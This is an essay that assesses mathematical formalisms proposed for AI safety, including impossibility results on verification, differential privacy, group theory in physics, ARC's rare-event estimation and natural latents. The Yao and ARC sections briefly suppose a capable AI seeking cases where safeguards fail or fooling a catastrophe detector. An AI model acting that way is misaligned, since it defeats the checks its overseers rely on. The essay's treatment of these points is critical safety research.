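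Yao's argument about verification has a better basis. Yao turns any logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true in every case. A fast method for verifying all policies could therefore check all formulas quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This is a useful warning to anyone who hopes to train an arbitrary large network and verify it afterwards.

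However, a problem can be hard in general and easy for particular systems. Yao anticipates this objection and replies that worst cases matter for advanced AI, because a capable system will seek out the rare situations in which safeguards fail. That is a good reason to cover the worst inputs to a given system, but Yao's theorem is about the systems that are hardest to verify, and developers can avoid building those. For example, the proof about the tank is only a few lines long, even though it covers the worst thing the AI system could do.

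Yao also claims that the barrier remains when society tolerates a few errors, such as one in a billion. But the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest possible nonzero error rate, which allow no errors at all. If a system has *m* yes-or-no inputs and every combination is equally likely, a single bad combination gives an error rate of 2^(−*m*). One in a billion is below that rate only if *m* is 29 or less. A system that small has at most 537 million input combinations, and a computer could test them all.

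Yao's suggestions include limiting AI systems to those that people can verify and building systems that are safe by construction. Both assume that some useful systems can be safe, and both are close to what Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

### Catastrophes that are not disasters

A companion paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), uses mathematics related to catastrophe theory to make the stronger claim that every useful neural network must fail catastrophically. It starts from the fact that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function, including dangerous ones. But this doesn't mean that a particular network will approximate a dangerous function.

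Yao also relies on Hassler Whitney's work on singularities, the folds and cusps that Thom later included in his list. Whitney proved that in a typical smooth map from one plane to another, folds lie along curves and cusps are isolated points, so most places have neither. This is evidence against Yao's claim that almost every smooth function has singularities densely packed throughout its domain. The function *x*³ − 3*x*, for example, turns around at only two points. A mathematical catastrophe also need not be a disaster, and nothing harmful happens at either of these points.

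The paper's strongest evidence comes from experiments showing that attackers can often change a network's answer by altering an input so slightly that people don't notice. This is a serious weakness in existing networks, but it doesn't prove that every useful network must have disastrous failures. Yao also concludes that no such network can guarantee the safety of another. That doesn't follow either, because an unreliable AI system can write a proof and a small, ordinary program can check it.

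Other impossibility claims depend on demanding definitions. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control of advanced AI, which includes predicting everything the system does, is unattainable. Safety doesn't always require such prediction. Programmers can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves even if they can't predict which moves it will make.

Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, are more careful about what they have shown. They find that a system can't be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, and state that this holds for strict mathematical definitions of those terms. An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning only if it always matches or exceeds what people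 can do.

A puzzle shows how these requirements can conflict. If the system is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?", either "yes" or "no" would be false, so an accurate system has to decline. A person who trusts the system can work this out and correctly say that it will not answer "no". Because the person can answer a question that the system cannot, the system falls short of human-level reasoning as Panigrahy and Sharan define it. It could still be safe and useful, because few people need it to answer that question.

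## Formalisms that added knowledge

Most of the formalisms described so far failed at least in part, so a list of what they had in common could mislead. Difficult mathematics, for example, is a warning sign only if successful theories use it less often than failed ones. Differential privacy and the use of group theory in quantum physics clearly succeeded, though they looked doubtful in some of the same ways. Two cases picked with hindsight can't show how often a strange new formalism succeeds, but even one shows that a formalism with a warning sign can still succeed.

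### A definition of privacy

Differential privacy is a condition on procedures that publish information from people's data. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues stated it in 2006. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours *x* and *x*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*)

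One person's data can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy.

Randomized response, a survey method from the 1960s, meets this condition. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

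| | Chance of saying "yes" | Chance of saying "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has cheated | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Has not cheated | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who cheated as from someone who didn't, and the reverse holds for a "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that a colleague had cheated should raise that estimate only to 25 percent after hearing "yes".

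The survey is still useful. If a fraction *p* of people have cheated, the expected fraction of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2. If 4,000 of 10,000 people say "yes", about 3,000 have probably cheated, with a typical error of 87.

Much less noise is needed if people trust someone to hold their true answers. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016; the journal version of the 2006 paper) shows how to calculate how much noise to add for any question from how much one person can change the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, however large the database is. With ε = ln 3, the typical error in the number of cheats falls from 87 to 1.3.

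### How privacy loss adds up

The definition's most useful consequence is composition. If one procedure has a privacy loss of ε₁ and another has a loss of ε₂, publishing both results has a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. If someone answers the tax question five times with new coin tosses, five "yes" answers are 3⁵ = 243 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer. The colleague's suspicion should then rise from 10 percent to 96 percent. Whoever holds the data can therefore limit the total loss in advance and stop answering questions when it reaches that limit. The rule also applies when two hospitals have patients in common but publish their results separately.

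Earlier notions of privacy often lacked this property. One of them, *k*-anonymity, requires each published record to match at least *k* − 1 others in details such as age and postcode. But if everyone in Alice's group has cancer, the table reveals her diagnosis. Two tables can also reveal it together if one shows she has cancer or asthma and the other shows she has cancer or diabetes. Dwork and colleagues objected that *k*-anonymity describes the form of a table but doesn't directly capture what people can learn from it.

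Differential privacy also forbids publishing the full records of one person in a thousand, chosen at random. By some average measures this is nearly harmless, because each person is probably safe, but it completely exposes the people chosen. More surprisingly, the definition rules out every procedure without randomness, except those that ignore the data. The definition also makes no assumptions about an attacker's prior knowledge or computing power, whereas Goldreich's rule for cryptographers allowed assumptions about computing power.

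The everyday word "privacy" covers more than differential privacy does. Suppose a differentially private study finds that smokers often get lung disease, and an insurer who knows that Alice smokes raises her premium. The study has harmed her, but it would have done so even without her data. Dwork and colleagues discuss a similar example, so readers know which harms the definition leaves out. The 2006 paper called the property "indistinguishability", and its theorems didn't depend on the more attractive name that came later.

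### The dispute over the 2020 census

In 2008, the US Census Bureau used a variant of differential privacy for a map of commuting patterns, only two years after the definition appeared. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) lists later work by Google, Apple, Uber and Microsoft. For the 2020 census, the bureau added noise to counts for the whole country and successively smaller areas, then adjusted the results to make them consistent.

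Adjusting noisy figures does not reduce privacy if the adjustment uses nothing else from the data. But the bureau published each state's population without noise, and an exact figure can't be differentially private, so the theorem did not cover everything the bureau released. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the effects on electoral districts, called the system's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

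Most of the public dispute was about accuracy. Early tests alarmed many people who use census data, and Alabama officials sued to block the method, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The case was eventually dropped, and states drew their voting districts with the noisy figures. In June 2026, the order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned random noise in new census products. The bureau must now group or round figures, or withhold them as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

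Noise does make figures less accurate, and the theory doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up, because policymakers choose ε. But grouping figures brings back the problem of combining them. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, illustrates this with a county that has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose they have these numbers of employees:

| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
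| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Published total | 32 | 13 | |

Suppose the bureau also publishes a total of 20 for the two publicly owned businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company. Each published total covers two businesses, but together the totals reveal the number of employees at a single business. Adding the brewery total to the publicly owned total and subtracting the South Bend total gives 32 + 20 − 28 = 24. This counts the North Bend brewery twice and nothing else, so that brewery must have 12 employees.

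The bureau could prevent this by publishing fewer totals, but then people would learn less about the county. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, one expert said that counties with only a few hundred people might get no published data. The order also moves the bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census. Johnson and Bowen point out in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the bureau had shown those standards to be inadequate by simulating attacks on its own data. In August 2026, the bureau indefinitely delayed the latest one-year results of its main annual survey. IHEP (2026) and more than 100 other organisations protested. The ban is a policy choice and doesn't refute any theorem about differential privacy.

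### The "group plague"

Group theory took much longer to prove useful in physics. A group here is a set of changes that leave something the same, such as quarter turns of a square. Electrons are identical, so swapping two of them changes nothing observable. In the late 1920s, Eugene Wigner used this symmetry to sort the energy levels of atoms into classes that electrons don't normally move between.

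Werner Heisenberg had tried to do the same with older algebra. For three electrons, his method gave the right number of classes and the right sizes, and he thought it agreed with Wigner's. But Scholz's *Introducing Groups into Quantum Theory (1926-1930)* shows that some swaps of electrons mix Heisenberg's classes together, so they can't be the separate classes he was looking for. Group theory already provided the correction, but Heisenberg didn't notice.

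Many physicists disliked the use of group theory in physics. In 1928, Paul Ehrenfest complained to Wolfgang Pauli about the many papers on the "group-pest", none of which he could read beyond the first page. Ehrenfest was only asking for help, and he encouraged work on the subject, but opponents adopted the word. According to nLab, some of them felt that such formal mathematics had no place in physics. Max Born told the mathematician Hermann Weyl in 1930 that he supported throwing group theory out of the study of atoms and molecules as far as possible.

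The opponents had a good alternative. When two electrons swap places, the function that describes them must change sign. In 1929, the American physicist John Slater built this rule into the form of the function. If *f* and *g* are possible states of one electron, two electrons can have the function

*f*(1)*g*(2) − *f*(2)*g*(1)

Swapping electrons 1 and 2 reverses the sign. If *f* and *g* are the same state, the result is zero, so two electrons can't share a state. For more electrons, a determinant, which students learn in basic algebra, has the same properties. *John Clarke Slater* (Morse, 1982) quotes the physicist J. H. Van Vleck, who thought this step seemed obvious in retrospect, yet nobody took it for almost two years after Pauli supplied the last idea it required.

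Physicists could do many calculations without group theory, but they needed it for some general results. Slater was right that they could calculate the energies of atoms without it. Chemists managed without Weyl's group-based theory of molecular bonds because another method was easier and worked better for most organic molecules. But Born admitted in 1931 that he couldn't restate Weyl's proofs while completely avoiding the "group pest", so he gave the formulas without the proofs.

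### The tenth particle

By the early 1960s, experiments had revealed a confusing number of new particles. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently proposed that the strong nuclear force has an approximate symmetry called SU(3). This symmetry sorts particles into families of only certain sizes, including 8, 10 and 27.

*An introduction to the quark model* (2012) describes nine known particles that would fit a family of ten. In the table, hypercharge (*Y*) and isospin (*I*) are numbers physicists use to classify particles. Each row contains 2*I* + 1 particles.

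| Particles | *Y* | *I* | Approximate mass (MeV) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four deltas | 1 | 3/2 | 1,232 |
| Three sigma-stars | 0 | 1 | 1,385 |
| Two xi-stars | −1 | 1/2 | 1,530 |
| One missing particle | −2 | 0 | ? |

If the symmetry were exact, all ten would have the same mass. Gell-Mann and Susumu Okubo therefore assumed that it fails in a particular simple way, which gives the formula

*M* = *a*₁ + *a*₂*Y* + *a*₃(*I*(*I* + 1) − *Y*²/4)

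In the family of ten, *I* = 1 + *Y*/2, so the squares cancel and the expression in brackets simplifies to 2 + 3*Y*/2. The mass must therefore change by the same amount from each row to the next. The known gaps are 153 and 145 MeV, so the missing particle should have a mass of about 1,680 MeV.

Gell-Mann announced this prediction at a conference in Geneva in July 1962 and named the particle omega-minus. Ne'eman had planned to announce it too, but the chair called on Gell-Mann first. In 1964, a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory reported a particle with a mass of 1,686 ± 12 MeV, according to *Mass Determination of New Particle States* (2009). Later measurements put the mass at about 1,672 MeV. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) also gives 1,672 as the predicted mass, which overstates the accuracy of a good prediction.

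Someone who knew nothing about groups could have extended the row of masses to 1,680, but would have had no reason to expect another particle, let alone exactly one with a negative charge. Those predictions came from the symmetry, and the experiment could have refuted them.

### Warning signs in good theories

Both successes had features that would have worried a strict judge, and that also appeared in failed theories.

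| Warning sign | In a failure | In a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A familiar word with a narrow meaning | "Tension" at Gartree prison | "Privacy" |
| Simpler methods give the same results | Thom's theorem in the dog model | Groups in calculations of atomic energies |
| The theory leaves a number open | The weights for sickness and welfare visits at Gartree | The choice of ε |
| An assumption is known to be false | Meetings in which nobody remembers what happened earlier | An exact symmetry between particles of different masses |

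The details distinguish the good theories from the bad ones better than the warning signs do. No observation favoured one set of weights at Gartree over another. The choice of ε is also open, but each value has an exact meaning, and anyone can calculate how much accuracy it loses. SU(3) was only approximate, but its supporters had a definite numerical rule for how it failed. Losada had no such rule for how memory would change his equations.

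In both successes, as with Shannon's channel capacity, the mathematics led to conclusions that nobody had deliberately built in. A few people could also check some of these conclusions early. Cryptographers could work through composition on paper in 2006. Wigner and Weyl could see by 1930 that groups organised the theory of spectra, but anyone who couldn't follow the mathematics had to take their word for it. Born's admission in 1931 was better evidence for outsiders because he was an opponent.

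In 1930, a critic could have correctly said that physicists did not need group theory to calculate atomic energies, but would have been wrong to conclude that they would never need it. Physicists later used it to predict the omega-minus, a particle found more than three decades after Wigner's first papers. No one could have foreseen this use in 1930, because the particles that led to the prediction were still unknown.

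Demanding an explanation first would also have been a mistake, because physicists didn't understand why the mass formula worked so well until decades later. Some had warned that other particles might drastically shift the omega-minus's mass, as *Yuval Ne'eman and How He Influenced My Life and Career* (2009) recalls. The objection was reasonable, but the experiment settled the matter in less than two years.

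Progress in applying group theory to physics was slow for about two decades, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the early hostility, because the Nazis also broke up the research community at Göttingen, where supporters and sceptics had worked together. Wigner and a few others kept working on the subject, and in the 1940s Giulio Racah made it useful to spectroscopists. The backlash against catastrophe theory may have slowed progress in a similar way, though ecologists continued to study folds under other names.

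Not using a theory is much less risky than stopping work on it. Slater lost little by calculating atomic energies his own way. Born went further. He persuaded his assistant Walter Heitler to give up the idea that groups were important for molecular bonds, and was proud of it. If everyone in every field had followed that advice, physicists in 1962 would have had to develop the mathematics of symmetry from scratch before they could predict the tenth particle.

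## Tests for a proposed alignment framework

The eight tests here try to judge a framework by what its mathematics does and how it connects to real systems. This is fairer than using a list of warning signs, which would have led readers to reject group theory along with the positivity ratio. Most of the tests take an afternoon with the paper, and none requires the reader to follow the hardest proof.

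### Testing the mathematics and the words

The quickest test is to assume the theorem's conclusion without proof and list which predictions or designs change. The framework passes if something specific is lost, such as a number, a bound or a reason to reject a rival explanation. Catastrophe theory's model of dog aggression failed this test because all its predictions survived. The test can be unfair to theorems whose purpose is assurance. Someone who assumes that an encryption scheme is secure makes the same predictions as someone with a security proof, but has less reason to believe them. The list should therefore also include any reasons for believing the predictions that are lost without the proof.

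A reader can test a framework's wording by replacing each suggestive term with a label such as G1 and rewriting the main claim. The framework passes if the argument still works and its authors argue separately that each everyday word fits. Statisticians faced this problem long before AI researchers did. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's complaint that investigators name the factors they extract from test scores, then imply that the factors exist independently of the scores. Some names are justified, though, as "privacy" largely was.

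Titles need a similar check. A reviewer can write the theorem's conditions and conclusion in plain words and compare them with the title and abstract. The title alone should not lead readers to expect much more than the theorem proves, as happened with the good regulator theorem. *formal-mathfin*, a library of machine-checked results in financial mathematics, labels 19 of its 804 entries as proving less than the results they are named after. A misleading title is a reason to rename a theorem, but the theorem may still be useful.

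### Testing the connection to the world

A framework should rule something out. To test this, an evaluator lists several things an AI system might do, including some that a sensible person would expect, and marks those that the framework forbids or makes unlikely. The framework passes if at least one marked behaviour is observable and the definitions alone don't exclude it. Expected utility over whole histories fails because it fits any behaviour. A very general principle, such as Hamilton's, can fail unfairly if someone tests it without the details that scientists add to it, but scientists have to fix those details before seeing the data.

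The next test is to check every condition of the theorem, including those in footnotes, against the real system, as with the robot that could switch itself off or go through a door. A framework passes if the important conditions hold, or if the conclusion changes only slightly when they fail. Counting violations would be misleading, because no real system meets every condition exactly. Particle physicists, for example, succeeded with a symmetry they knew was approximate.

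Every quantity in the claim also needs a measurement. Two people who follow the same written procedure should get roughly the same number, and a reasonable change to the procedure should not reverse the conclusion. "Tension" at Gartree prison fails the second requirement. A repeatable procedure can still measure the wrong thing. For example, two examiners may agree perfectly on how often a chatbot refuses requests without learning whether it is honest.

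Evaluators should then compare the framework with the best simple alternative, giving both the same data and computing power. The framework passes if it performs better by a useful margin or does something the alternative can't. New methods often perform worse than mature ones at first, so a poor early result is weak evidence against the framework unless the gap stays the same even as the framework improves.

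The final test is to ask the authors which result would make them give up the framework, and by when. A good answer is a result that could happen soon. The hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths were precise enough for everyone to recognise their refutation. An answer can still mislead if the authors choose an unlikely failure or keep postponing the date.

### Young theories and deployed systems

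The same tests should be much stricter when someone uses a theory to justify deployment than when they use it to guide research. Researchers who rely on a wrong theory may lose a few years of work, but a developer who relies on one to release a dangerous system harms other people.

| Test | What to ask of a young theory | What to ask before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the theorem | Say what a proof would add | Show which part of the safety argument needs it |
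| Rename the terms | Mark the words that lack a definition | Define them all |
| Compare title with theorem | State the narrow result in the abstract | Do the same in public safety claims |
| List what is ruled out | Name one forbidden observation | Search this system for forbidden behaviour |
| Check each condition | List them | Check them in the running system |
| Find the measurement | Sketch one | Have outsiders repeat it |
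| Compare with a simpler method | Name the rival | Beat it, or cover a risk that it misses |
| Ask what would end it | Name a result and a date | Name the result that would halt deployment |

Singular learning theory belongs in the middle column for now. A developer who released a system because of a guaranteed safe AI proof would have to meet the standards in the right-hand column for both the proof and the world model.

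### Heuristic arguments and the contest with sampling

Mathematicians often estimate things they can't prove by assuming that events are independent unless they know of a connection. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If *N* and *N* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one *N* in 190. But they are connected; for instance, they are either both odd or both even. Allowing for such connections raises the estimate to about one in 145, which agrees well with actual counts.

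The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it gives a best guess that can change when someone points out more structure. ARC wants to apply the idea to neural networks. At the time of its researcher Mark Xu's interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), ARC hoped to define a "mechanistic anomaly", roughly a case where a network behaves normally for an abnormal reason.

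By 2025 ARC had a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* illustrates with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The overall probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three independent parts could estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

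ARC conjectures that for every kind of network, some estimator does at least as well as random sampling in roughly the same computing time, if given a suitable explanation of the network. In the time sampling needs for 1/*ε*² runs, the estimator's squared error must be at most *ε*² times the variance of a single run. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

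The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that untried inputs resemble the ones it has tried. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and its known structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ until somebody explained why the network keeps producing 1s.

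Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for simple layered networks with random weights. Suppose a unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero. We can calculate its average output, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, without running the network. The next layer adds up many such outputs, so its inputs follow a bell curve only approximately. The method therefore passes means, covariances and higher-order corrections, called cumulants, from layer to layer, up to a chosen order *K*.

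For a network of fixed depth and large width *n*, Wu and colleagues proved that the method reaches a mean squared error of about *ε*² in time proportional to *n*/*ε*². Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*². The theorem requires independent, normally distributed weights and inputs, polynomial activation functions, and a target *ε*² no larger than about 1/*n*². They also ran experiments, including these at width 256:

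| Hidden layers | Best versions of the method against sampling with equal arithmetic |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once *K* reaches 4 |

### Applying the tests to ARC's work

The theory clearly improved the method. An analysis of errors led Wu and colleagues to adjust the method in two ways, including tracking powers of each unit's output separately. When they removed the adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider. The theory also rules out most possible results, because it predicts that the error falls in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*, where *n* is the network's width. With *K* = 3, doubling the width should divide the error by eight. The measured errors followed the predicted curves closely for wide networks.

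The estimates are also easy to check. Wu and colleagues compared theirs with the average of about 17 billion random runs, and anyone with enough computing power could do the same. The probability of a real catastrophe would be much harder to measure, because someone has to build a detector that recognises one. ARC acknowledges that a network smarter than the detector could fool it.

Sampling is the obvious simpler method, but it does especially badly on rare events. Using as many arithmetic operations as 5,695 random runs, the new method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. That many random runs would usually include no such event. However, the current program spends most of its running time on steps other than arithmetic, which this comparison leaves out.

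The evidence is more mixed on real language models. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reported that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but did not beat red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that cause the rare output. Red-teaming is the more important comparison because developers who want to find failures already use it.

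The conditions are the main weakness. The result held in experiments without polynomial activation functions, but the requirement of random weights is more limiting because every useful network is trained. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees cover only random networks. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks.

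Training also causes a deeper problem. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals no more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, as the structure appears. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

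The title of the paper by Wu and colleagues passes, since it says that the networks are wide and random. The abstract goes further by suggesting a path to greatly reducing catastrophic risks. ARC's terms "mechanistic" and "explanation" also need care. If "mechanistic" were replaced with the label "G5", two researchers could disagree about whether a new algorithm was G5 and have no definition to settle it. An "explanation" in ARC's sense may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

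The general conjecture is harder to refute than the theorem about random networks. If an estimator fails on some network, a supporter can say that a good explanation exists but nobody has found it. ARC has a stricter version, in which an algorithm must find the explanation in roughly the time it takes to train the network. That version is more useful to developers, and repeated failures would count against it.

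ARC's leaders have said what failure would look like. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, calls its work a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". He thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but gives less than a 50 percent chance that finding these explanations is practical. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Winer writes that continued failure to solve simple examples with structure "will be a huge red flag".

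Neither ARC's work on estimation nor its older idea of detecting mechanistic anomalies could justify deploying a system today. The estimation work does well by the standards for a young theory, but the anomaly detection idea does not because, according to Winer, nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

### Natural latents and a biased coin

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two minds must share a concept. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. They want to know when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing what Bob's is.

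Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Knowing one batch of flips gives us about 3.9 bits of information about the other. A natural latent has to meet two conditions. Mediation means that once we know the latent, one batch tells us nothing more about the other. Redundancy means that either batch alone is enough to work out the latent.

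| Possible latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The coin's bias | Holds exactly | Each batch gives the bias only to within about 0.03 |
| Whether most of the first batch were heads | Fails, because the batches still share about 2.9 bits | Nearly holds, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty given the second batch |
| The complete first batch | Holds exactly | Fails, because the second batch can't reveal the order of the first |

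The bias comes closest, but we can't determine it exactly from a finite number of flips. A looser version of redundancy requires only that once we know one batch, the other gives no further information about the latent. This still fails slightly, because a second batch halves the variance of our estimate, which adds half a bit of information however many flips each batch contains. The errors for the two batches total one bit. Longer batches shrink this error only relative to the information the batches share, which is about 8.9 bits for two batches of a million flips.

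Wentworth and Lorell proved that any latent that mediates also determines any latent that is redundant. If the errors are *ε*_med for mediation and *ε*_red for redundancy, knowing the mediating latent leaves at most *ε*_med + 2*ε*_red of uncertainty about the redundant one. For the coin, knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch. Intuitively, any information that both batches reveal must come from the bias.

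Their second theorem is that, if both agents' latents mediate, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is also redundant. To see why she needs redundancy, suppose Bob uses the complete first batch as his latent. Alice's latent must then be a function of the first batch. Bob could equally have used the second batch, so her latent must be a function of that as well.

### Applying the tests to natural latents

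If we delete these theorems, we can still guess that people and AI systems share concepts such as temperature, and many researchers already thought so. But we lose a criterion for which concepts must carry over and a bound on how much is lost in translating them, so the theorems do improve on the informal idea.

The framework also rules out some cases. Suppose two sensors each read "hot" half the time and "cold" half the time, and disagree on one day in ten, so they share 0.53 bits. A latent that copies one sensor still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty once the other sensor's reading is known, while a constant latent leaves all 0.53 shared bits unexplained. No deterministic latent does much better than no latent at all, so Alice has no useful guarantee.

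Robert Adragna raised the opposite worry, that a dataset contains far too many natural latents. A collection of dogs has a natural latent for "dog", but perhaps also one for three-legged grey dogs and one for every other subset. A defender can reply that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. That is a reasonable start, but the theorems don't establish which latents an AI system will learn.

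The conditions are demanding because Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same two observations and make the same predictions about them, and Bob's latent must explain everything the observations share. The theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, so those errors do limited damage. Disagreement about predictions can do much more, as Wentworth warned in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

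Two agents can make nearly the same predictions and still need very different latents. In an invented example, Alice thinks that two files, each of a million random bits, are always unrelated. Bob thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the second file is a copy of the first. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. Alice needs no latent, but Bob needs one that records whether there was a copy and, if so, the whole file. His latent contains about 1,000 bits on average, and each file determines it to within about 0.011 bits, so it is an excellent natural latent for him. Alice has no latent from which to work it out. Human and AI predictions will often differ by more than 0.001.

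The result still holds if a "natural latent" is renamed "G6", since a G6 that meets the two conditions would be just as easy to translate. Calling it a "concept" needs more support. To find "honesty" inside a network, someone has to show that honesty is a G6 over some pair of observations, which is far from obvious. The full title, *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, omits the requirement of equal predictions, though the abstract states it in the second sentence.

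Anyone can compute the errors exactly for small examples. Wentworth and Lorell have also written that the looser kind of natural latent is relatively easy to look for in datasets, by finding three variables that each mediate between the other two. But *Natural Latents* contains no test on a trained network. It cites evidence that different networks often develop similar internal representations, which fits the theory but would also fit many other theories.

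A proper test of natural latents could use photographs of bicycles, in which two patches of the frame both reveal the bicycle's colour. Researchers would train many networks to predict one patch from another, check which networks have internal variables that mediate between the patches, and see whether colour can be calculated from those variables. They would need to check mediation first, or a defender could explain away any failure by saying the network didn't meet that condition. A simpler alternative is a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to find a concept in a network's activity. Engineers have little reason to use natural latents if the concepts they identify don't carry over better than those found by probes.

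*Natural Latents* doesn't say what result would make its authors abandon the approach, so it fails that test even allowing for how young the theory is. They could fix this by predicting the outcome of an experiment like the one with bicycles.

### What changes when proofs become cheap

Wentworth and Lorell have withdrawn a mathematical claim when it turned out to be wrong. They had conjectured that whenever a looser, "stochastic" latent exists, a "deterministic" one that the observations nearly determine also exists, with errors at most a constant factor larger. In August 2025 they published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One reader welcomed it as the first sign of progress on the core ideas in a long time.

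Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they worked through Wentworth and Lorell's proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged the mistake in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) and proved a version of the faulty step using a different measure of error. Harwood and Gillen tried and failed to prove the original conjecture, but guessed that an automated prover might succeed within a year or two.

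It took seven months to prove the conjecture. In August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models, Lorell published a proof with *C* = 1,771 that the proof checker Lean accepts. Other people, also using AI, soon brought *C* below 7.

The proof still gives little reason to think better of natural latents. For the coin, the exact bias has total errors of one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most 1,771 bits if *C* = 1,771, or at most 7 bits if *C* = 7. But a constant latent, which contains no information, has errors of only 3.9 bits. For the theorem to guarantee a latent that carries any information about this coin's bias, *C* would have to be below 3.9. A later computer proof showed that *C* is greater than 2, which rules out the hoped-for value of about 1.8 that numerical searches of small cases had suggested.

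Before AI could prove such theorems, a difficult proof was indirect evidence that a theory was worthwhile, because somebody had thought it worth months of work and had usually learned something about the subject by doing it. That evidence is now weaker. One person who improved the result said they had spent many tokens but little time on it, and did not consider it particularly important to the wider research programme. Lorell left the first proof out of his announcement because it was unfit for people to read.

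A checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended, as the university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* emphasises. Another contributor extended the theorem to more than two observations and was happy with the formal definitions, but later noticed that the proof covered only a weaker kind of natural latent than intended and had to extend it.

Judging a framework therefore has to depend more on its definitions, its conditions and the sizes of its constants. AI also makes some of that work easier. When one contributor proposed a stronger version of the conjecture, Claude found a counterexample with only two yes-or-no observations. A reader can now ask an AI system to prove a framework's main theorem without one of its conditions, or to find an absurd object that satisfies the framework's definitions, such as a propped-open door that counts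 as a good regulator. It is better to run these checks before publishing the framework.

### Would these tests stifle early theory?

Many theorists would object that tests like these end work on good ideas, because new theories have vague terms and no measurements. A strict committee in 1930 might have stopped Wigner's work on groups. The reader who welcomed the faulty proof about natural latents had previously feared that the whole approach was unworkable, and a funder who shared that fear might have cancelled the programme.

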